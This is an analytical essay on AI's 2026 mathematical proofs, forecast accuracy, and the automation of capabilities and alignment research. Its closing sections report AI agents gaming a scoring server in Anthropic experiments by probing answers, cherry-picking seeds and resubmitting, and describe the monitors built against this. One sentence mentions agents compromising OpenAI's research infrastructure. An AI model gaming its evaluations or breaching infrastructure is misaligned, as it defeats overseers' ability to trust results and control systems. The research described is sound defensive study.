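Four of the seven prize problems are still open: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the mass gap half of the Yang–Mills problem. Yam News reported in late November that OpenAI had published partial results on the Hodge and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures.

Forecasters had adjusted after Navier–Stokes, but only partly. Williams reports that superforecasters in wave 13 of LEAP gave a 10% chance that another prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. If they answered after 8 September, as the word "additional" in the question implies, less than four months remained. Their forecast was then equivalent to at least 28% a year, about seven times what the panel had implied a year earlier. The change was sensible, but the forecast's Brier score is still 0.81 if the Riemann proof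 counts.

The panel's 20% was a mediocre forecast, not an absurd one, if the experts expected prize problems to be solved in clusters. Somebody who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI becomes very good at mathematics by 2030 should expect it to solve several problems close together if it does. The two proofs would then be closer to one surprise than to two. The forecast would be much harder to defend if the experts assumed that prize problems would be solved independently at 4% a year, because the chance of two being solved within 14 months of the survey would then be about 1 in 800.

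Another excuse is that the problems were easier than they looked. OpenAI tried every open prize problem in September and solved only Navier–Stokes, so it may have been the easiest of the six. This is less convincing for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had often named it in advance as the result that would show how powerful AI had become. The excuse also implies that the forecasts were mistaken, since many people had judged a problem's difficulty by how long mathematicians had failed to solve it, which proved a poor guide to how long AI would take.

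Prediction markets may now be overcorrecting. Within a week of the Riemann announcement, the price for a solution to P versus NP before 2028 rose from about 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz considered this an overreaction, particularly the 16% that traders gave to a verified solution within 37 days. The Riemann proof is good evidence that another famous problem could be solved soon, but weak evidence about which one. AI models can be badly wrong in the other direction. Mowshowitz reproduces an answer in which Claude gave an effort to prove the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days. Claude's biggest mistake was to overlook that someone might be asking because the proof had already been found.

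### Why some questions have no official answer yet

Mathematicians have a checked proof for each of the two prize problems, but most forecasts about them have not formally come true. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on its own website, and the Clay Institute's two-year wait starts only when a qualifying outlet publishes it. If that happens in mid-2027, the Institute could accept the solution in mid-2029 at the earliest, in time for LEAP's 2030 question. If acceptance took seven years, as it did for Perelman's proof, the question would resolve as "no", and the median expert's forecast of 20% would score 0.04, which is excellent. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize, but none of the three conditions Mayland lists requires anyone to claim it.

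The Metaculus question may be harder to satisfy because it requires an AI system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. OpenAI's staff steered the agents on Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge's ideas were essential to the Riemann proof, so a strict judge could reject both. The median of 2035 was therefore partly a forecast about journal publication and how AI companies would choose to work. It still looks too late, but by less than the nine years between 2026 and 2035.

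For the Riemann hypothesis, publication is a practical obstacle as well as a formal one. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000. No journal can referee a proof that long in the ordinary way, so somebody will first have to find a much shorter version, which means working out which parts of the argument matter.

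### Whether a proof that nobody understands is research

Some critics think the missing explanation is more than an inconvenience. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make the fullest case in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. A proof, they argue, is special because it lets a mathematician see for herself why a statement is true. To do that, it must be intelligible, and mathematicians must be able to share and discuss its ideas, but millions of lines of code meet neither condition. One expert whom Quanta Magazine consulted found even Alpöge's short summary baffling, writing that "it reads like it was written by an insane person", and took the result seriously only because of the Lean code.

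This is a weak objection to the proof's correctness. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and that people usually trust them because somebody could, in principle, write them out formally. Alpöge's proof is already written formally, and anybody with a suitable computer can rerun the check.

The objection is much stronger as a claim about what mathematical research is for. Almost everyone already believed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so a bare confirmation adds little. In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between distant areas. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, he called prize problems "lighthouses" that attract human effort.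 He has also warned that AI could damage the field. If much of a problem's value is in what people learn while working on it, a proof that arrives before anyone has learned it leaves most of the work undone.

That makes digestion, the work of finding a proof's main ideas and restating them so that others can use them, a separate part of research. After Claude helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can reconstruct its ideas themselves, which he expects to take years.

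The October release suggests that mathematicians can come to understand opaque AI proofs. Number theorists made sense of the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks. They found no new concepts in it, but the connections it made were new and useful. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Alpöge suspects that most of his own argument is unnecessary and expects it to become far shorter.

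AI may also take over much of the digestion, and Claude has already written up its own August result as a paper. In June, Bubeck, who has good reason to praise OpenAI's models, described a different weakness. He said that a mathematician solves a problem as part of a wider programme, whereas the models "don't have broader agendas". In all the 2026 results described here, people had either posed the question long before or chosen the problem that led to it.

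## What the record implies for automating capabilities research

The famous problems that AI settled in 2026 were precisely stated, and a proof checker could confirm the answers. Problems in capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems more capable, are rarely like this. AI might become superhuman at proof years before it can do this research, or it might already be doing a good part of it. Forecasters have predicted when AI research will be automated, and since September 2026 there has been evidence about its automation from inside three of the leading AI companies.

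### The dated forecasts

In a 2025 pilot study, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The study measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used for a model with improvements in its algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress counts as having tripled in speed if effective compute grows as much in some two-year period, starting no later than January 2027, as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

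The median expert gave this tripling in the pace of progress a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When the organisers asked them to suppose that AI was outperforming human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved. The exact figures mean little with only 18 participants, and METR calls them suggestive. Still, most participants thought that AI could beat researchers at month-long projects without tripling the pace of progress.

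In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding and then advances to superintelligence within 2027. The project presented this as a plausible course of events, but its forecasters' own median dates were later, and they have since revised those dates several times. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The forecasters then moved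 their dates earlier in AI Futures Project (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and most sharply in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

The table uses the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, the author with the earliest dates. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI that the company would choose to keep over all its human research staff, even if it could hire the best researchers in the world.

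| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Automated coder | 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

His co-authors were less confident. In August, Eli Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. By November they too expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

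One of their methods is simple enough to work through. It starts from the coding uplift *u*, the number of times faster that AI makes software engineers, and assumes that the extra part, *u* − 1, doubles every *D* months. In August, Kokotajlo thought that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The time until then is

months = *D* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)).

His median estimates were *u* = 2 and *D* = 5, which give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with other starting points.

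| Uplift in August 2026 | Extra part doubles every 5 months | Every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in an April survey, while the top of the range that METR measured among software developers was 1.2. METR (2026) thought its own figures were probably too low, because developers tended to leave out of the study the tasks where they expected AI to help most. This large disagreement over the present uplift moves the date by less than two years. The assumption of steady doubling matters far more. Simon's 1957 prediction also depended on early successes continuing at the same rate, and this formula would not reveal an obstacle between an uplift of 4 and one of 20.

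### How forecasts did outside mathematics

If forecasters had underestimated the speed of progress only in mathematics, their dates for automating AI research might need no correction. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, compared 421 people's forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025 on five tests. All five relate to skills used in AI research, though one is mathematical.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
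|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Only the Cybench forecast was far too low, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The respondents had some advantages. They were looking one year ahead, most of them had worked or studied in AI, and some answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. Their forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was much worse. They expected it to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

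Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, but they forecast test scores no better than those who expected this to happen later. A person can evidently predict next year's scores correctly but misjudge what they will lead to, or the reverse.

The LEAP panel did badly on a longer forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the panel's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, when panelists forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

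The progress expected over five years came almost at once. One set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. The forecast was clearly too low, but it failed so quickly partly because the test had so few problems.

A similar failure followed in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, on a question about time horizons, for which METR ranks software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. At the start of the survey, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open,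 METR added a new Anthropic model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same experts gave 2050 as their median date for artificial general intelligence, which they defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

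Informed people have therefore underestimated AI in several areas, including mathematics. Their forecasts have been most accurate when they followed the field closely, looked only a year ahead and had a recent trend to extend. Forecasts about automated research usually concern something several years away that has no test score, so the good record of one-year forecasts offers them little support.

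### What the companies have found

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its first target, a research intern, on time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the target, chose its own metrics (Fortune, 2026) and announced the result, so this is a weaker success than a forecast that someone else judged correct.

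The figures behind the announcement show a large change in how OpenAI's researchers work. In January, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, agents across the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day. The number of experiments per researcher was also at its highest since records began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had grown too.

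People still directed much of the work. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI does not claim that research as a whole has become 3.1 times faster, and warns that other bottlenecks will probably limit the overall pace.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the most direct measurement, made by a small METR team that spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

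The twofold estimate is the middle of a wide range. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Different ways of analysing the test scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR's team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

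Even people who expected automated research early did not expect AI to speed up progress this much so soon. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model put the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November below 4%. If the inference is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

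To meet Anthropic's formal threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it.

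A related dispute concerns earlier models. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that its mid-July models were below an early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His description doesn't measure how much faster the work is going, so it is much weaker evidence than METR's measurements.

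Anthropic may be ahead of its rivals in using AI for research, which would fit with METR's estimate being lower when it included other companies' models. By late 2026, AI had measurably sped up research in at least one leading company, though probably by less than the factor of three in the 2025 pilot study.

### Checking an experiment

The methods that worked in mathematics depended on exact feedback in training. Capabilities research has a weaker substitute, the experiment.

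Testing an idea in capabilities research costs more and takes longer than checking a proof. AlphaProof's main training run used the equivalent of 4,000 chips for 20 days. If researchers could judge a new training method only by repeating that run, the same chips could test about 18 methods a year. In practice, researchers save a great deal of time by trying most methods on small models first, but some improvements disappear in large models, and finding out which ones takes a large run.

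Results are also noisy. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* test problems, the standard error of its score, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is about

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so the standard error is 1.8 percentage points for a model that solves 80% of them, and about 2.5 points for the difference between two such models. If a new training method truly adds one point, a single comparison could easily show a loss, and the benchmark would need about 12,800 problems for that point to equal two standard errors. Testing both models on the same problems reduces the noise, but random variation between training runs adds some back.

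The noise becomes more harmful when an AI tries many ideas, a problem mathematicians don't have when they check proofs in Lean. If an AI tested 1,000 changes that do nothing, about 23 would appear to help by more than two standard errors. Someone would have to retest those 23, and an AI that learned only from the first results would learn some false lessons.

The goal is also less clear than in theorem proving. A company wants a model that is more useful in general, and a test score is only a proxy for that. Epoch AI warns that even RE-Bench, which METR designed to measure the automation of AI research, has unusually "clean" tasks, with quick feedback and little parallel work, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. By the end of 2025, AI had beaten the human baseline on RE-Bench but had not replaced the researchers.

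Some capabilities research is nearly as easy to check as a proof. One RE-Bench task is to speed up a small program that runs on a graphics chip. A computer can time the new version and compare its output with the old one's, so an AI can try thousands of versions with almost no help. Such work contributes to progress by making training cheaper, but its share of capabilities research limits how much automating it can achieve.

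### How the remaining work limits the speed-up

Suppose that AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is then

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes ten days and AI speeds up eight days of the work tenfold. That work then takes 0.8 days and the rest still takes two, so the project takes 2.8 days, about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take two days, so the speed-up could not exceed 5.

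| Share of work that AI speeds up | Made 10 times faster | Made 100 times faster | Done instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Making AI much faster at the tasks it already does speeds up research less than extending it to more of the work. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, a further tenfold gain in its speed raises the overall speedup only from 3.6 times to 4.8 times. Proofs of famous theorems are weak evidence of how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks.

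Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues, for example, that a company can produce eight times as much code without doing eight times as much research. If half of the original work was something other than coding, and each result still needed as much of that work as before, even instant coding could only double the number of results. Much of the extra code must then test ideas that people would previously have considered not worth the effort. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which coding agents increased the amount of code but not of finished software, because people could not review the code fast enough.

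Amdahl's law assumes that the slow parts stay the same size. Researchers with more time to think might choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's that allows for this:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Here "labour" includes work by AI, and "software progress" means better algorithms and training methods. We can compare the two formulas by treating experiments as the fixed 20% of the work.

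| Increase in research labour, with the same experiment compute | Amdahl's law, 20% fixed | Greenblatt's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 44.7 |

The two formulas give almost the same result at ten times the labour, but at a thousand times, one predicts a modest acceleration and the other something like decades of progress in a year. Today's evidence comes from the low end of this table, so we cannot tell from it which formula is more accurate. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

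Cotra uses METR's estimate to infer how much AI is helping researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms are advancing faster, they must be advancing at more than twice the old rate to double the overall rate of progress, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 times. She then gives labour and experiments equal weight, so the labour speed-up is the square of this figure, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 times to allow for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

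If her estimate is roughly right, AI has made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, but because of bottlenecks the company's models are improving only twice as fast as before.

Tadepalli doubts that the labour gain is so large. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if experiment compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Allowing for this growth in compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50% instead of 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Both could be right, because training a final model and running experiments are different uses of compute.

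The objection matters for forecasts because companies can copy software but have to buy chips. If much of the acceleration came from buying experiment compute faster, it will continue only as long as the companies can keep increasing their purchases. The companies may also choose to slow down. In July, after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

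### What success in mathematics predicts

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the most direct inference from the mathematics. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he wrote that its methods should extend to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted by Mowshowitz). He counts making AI better at making AI among these things.

The first half of his claim has good support. Scores rose quickly in mathematics and on software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tests, and in all of these a computer can check the answer. The second half depends on the word "definitely", because some research results are easier to test than others. A faster program for a graphics chip is definitely testable, a one-point gain on a test can be checked at some expense, and whether a new line of research will produce useful results in two years can hardly be tested at all. His inference therefore covers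 a large part of capabilities research, but it does not establish that AI will soon do all of it. By Amdahl's law, automating a large part is enough to speed up the work several times.

Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, thinks that success in mathematics need not carry over to other kinds of work. He considers it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s and early 2030s, AI will be vastly superhuman in formal subjects and still worse than people at most office jobs. A year after first making this forecast, he thought he had, if anything, underestimated progress in mathematics.

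A test by Epoch AI is consistent with his view. Its researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In October, a month after the Navier–Stokes proof, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" automate the organisation. However, 11 tasks from one organisation are weak evidence, and few of Epoch AI's jobs resemble training a model.

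Hilton's forecast is also narrower than it sounds, because it sets aside the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. He wanted to show that superhuman mathematics was likely even without that speedup, so people cannot fairly cite him as predicting that AI research will resist automation. METR found the kind of speedup he set aside when it looked at Anthropic.

His picture raises a difficulty for METR's measurement, which tracked progress mainly on tasks with clear answers. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast on those tasks and no faster on anything else, the main result would look the same. Such models could keep getting better at mathematics and coding without ever learning to choose a research direction. But the finding that AI caused most of the acceleration would still matter, because research produced the improvement, regardless of the kind of task on which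 it was measured.

Cotra's forecasts allow a comparison between five subjects. In January 2026 she chose two tasks in each, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed the forecasts in mid-August.

| Area | Task she gave 80% | Task she gave 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the year's hardest olympiad problem: done in July | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |
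| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear, probably not done | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not done |

The mathematics paper was a borderline case, because AI could prove results of that quality but might not explain them well enough to write the paper alone. She judged mathematics well ahead of her forecasts, the two areas involving games a little ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. Organising a wedding has no difficult steps, but the work lasts for months, other people keep changing their plans, and no program can check the result. Research shares these last three features to some degree.

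Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and Cotra pointed out that tasks that are easy to specify in advance are also unusually easy for AI. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat progress in mathematics as a measure of progress in general. Cotra did not think she should automatically raise her odds of more extreme developments because the early milestones had been reached. In November she called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the past couple of years.

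### A worked example of updating

Bayes' rule helps to show why a measurement of research should move a forecaster more than a theorem. The numbers here are only illustrative. Before the mathematical results of 2026, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI is progressing fast in general, research included, and an 80% chance that progress is slow. She thinks that results like these are ten times as likely if progress is fast. Her new probability of fast progress is

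(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) = 2 / 2.8 ≈ 71%.

This large change depends on her having considered only two possibilities. Suppose instead that she had split the 80% into a 20% chance that progress is fast in mathematics only and a 60% chance that it is slow everywhere. The theorems are just as likely under fast progress in mathematics only as under fast general progress, so both get the factor of ten:

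(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 1) = 2 / 4.6 ≈ 43%.

The same theorems now leave fast general progress less likely than not, at 43%. A second, independent set of equally impressive theorems would raise that only to 49%. More theorems could never raise it above 50%, because they are equally likely under both kinds of fast progress, and she began by thinking the two kinds equally likely.

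Evidence about research can distinguish them. Suppose that, after the first set of theorems, she learns of a measured speed-up in AI research, and considers it three times as likely under fast general progress as under either alternative. Her 43% becomes

(2 × 3) / (2 × 3 + 2 + 0.6) = 6 / 8.6 ≈ 70%.

A factor of three from research has moved her much further than another factor of ten from mathematics would have. The right factor depends on how much she trusts METR's estimate, including the part Anthropic redacted. If she thinks AI could produce the same speed-up just by being good at checkable tasks, the factor is close to one, and she should stay near 43%.

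## What the record implies for automating alignment research

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI said it aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. It planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured and put Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge.

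That arrangement ended within a year, when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike now works on the same problem at Anthropic. In January 2026, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Claude was writing almost all of his colleagues' research code, running standard experiments mostly by itself, and reading most of the transcripts they search for bad behaviour. He still called aligning superintelligence "an unsolved problem".

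OpenAI's deadline of July 2027 was for solving the whole alignment problem. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarised the plan as using an automated researcher to solve "the rest of the problem", so the researcher would have to arrive well before the deadline. With about seven months left, the researcher may be nearly on time, but a solution by then looks very unlikely. OpenAI also said success would require evidence and arguments that convince the machine-learning and safety communities. Most disagreements about alignment have no test like the proof checker that mathematicians can run when they disagree about a proof.

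### How people can check alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that some alignment research is much easier for people to evaluate than the rest, and that they should be most optimistic about automating that part. Theorems about learning systems are the easiest to check, followed by experiments with a numerical score. Judgements about whether a method will still work on more capable models are the hardest.

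Some theorems concern debate, a proposed way of checking an AI's long arguments in which a second AI looks for a flaw and a person judges only the step it points to. One task is to prove when debate gives the right verdict. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and is sound exactly when every step is. Suppose also that the second AI always finds a faulty step if there is one, and that the person can always tell whether a single step is faulty. If the argument is sound, the step the second AI points to will hold up and the person will accept the argument. If it is not, the person will see a faulty step and reject it. The person therefore reaches the right verdict by checking one step instead of 1,000.

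This version is trivial, and researchers want harder ones, such as one where the judge sometimes makes mistakes. The record of theorem proving applies almost directly to such work because a proof checker can verify the result. Anyone who expects AI to take decades to prove a precisely stated theorem about debate is probably making the same mistake as the forecasters of 2025. But a proof does not establish that real judges and arguments meet its conditions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whereas the evidence that a model is safe consists mostly of probabilities that depend on one another.

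Weak-to-strong supervision is an example of a scored experiment. People may one day have to train AI that is smarter than they are, so researchers imitate the situation by training a strong model on the answers of a weak one. They measure the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak model's score on a test, *c* is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and *s* is its score after training on the weak model's answers. If these are 60%, 80% and 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

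When alignment research is measured by a score, AI agents can try thousands of ideas for raising it, much as provers try thousands of proofs. The theorem-proving record therefore applies in part, but a high score, unlike an accepted proof, may come from chance or a trick.

In the third kind of work, a company might have to decide whether a training method that stopped its current model from lying will also work on the next one. Putting the new model in situations where it could do serious harm would be unsafe, so researchers have to infer the answer from tests on weaker models, examinations of the model's internals and similar evidence. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call this a fuzzy task because it has no clear criteria for success and experts may reasonably disagree. They add that people's judgement on some fuzzy tasks is systematically flawed.

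Combining the evidence is one such task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each suggesting that a new model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. To put illustrative numbers on this, start with a 50% chance of scheming, and let each paper's result be twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then

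0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5%.

That is about fifty times as high. Another ten papers based on the same theory would leave it at 5%, so an AI that produced thousands of papers would not necessarily make anyone safer.

Carlsmith worries most about research that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, which he calls conceptual research. People have a fairly weak record of evaluating such work, in philosophy for example. He thinks much alignment research is closer to ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. The history of theorem proving is almost no guide to when AI will do conceptual research well, because all of theorem proving's successes came where something outside the researcher's own judgement could confirm the answer.

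### AI agents on scored problems

Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 tested how well AI agents do alignment research when there is a score to improve. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave agents the weak-to-strong problem. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) asked agents for training methods to reduce each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

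| | Weak-to-strong, April | Ten bad behaviours, August |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Nine, using Claude Opus 4.6 | Five per behaviour, using Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Time | Five days | Up to 48 hours per behaviour |
| Human comparison | Two researchers, seven days | 28 researchers, up to eight hours each |
| Agents' best result | PGR of 0.97 | 26% to 96% of the possible improvement |
| People's best result | PGR of 0.23 | Lower on all seven behaviours that people tried |

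In the first experiment, the agents proposed ideas, trained models, submitted predictions to a server that returned the PGR, and shared their findings on a forum. They did better when each started from a different, loosely described direction. Otherwise, they soon converged on a few approaches. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* also reports that the work cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

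The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 overstates the agents' advantage. They started from the researchers' code and worked for 800 hours in total, more than twice the 336 hours two people have in a week. They could also submit as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

Some of the agents cheated. Some changed their answer to one question at a time and checked whether the score rose, which let them extract the correct answers to the questions they were least sure of. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept whichever version happened to score best. On a set of mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was often correct, so it could ignore the weak model. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they blocked one trick, the agents found others.

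Trying the methods on other data and models is a better test. The best method worked on new mathematics and programming data, but another worked only on the mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method badly. So far, the experiment is good evidence that agents can improve a score on small models, but weak evidence that they can improve the models people use.

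The August experiment had stronger defences. Agents never saw the test questions, and one test for each behaviour was hidden from them entirely. The score combined several other tests using a geometric mean, so an agent that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero. A separate AI read the code for each method before the agent could run it, and the evaluator rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

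For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on the hidden test. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these were resubmissions of the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and none became a reported result.

The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the 28 researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. It is more telling that agents given a researcher's idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own. The experiment therefore detected no benefit from human guidance on which method to try for problems like these.

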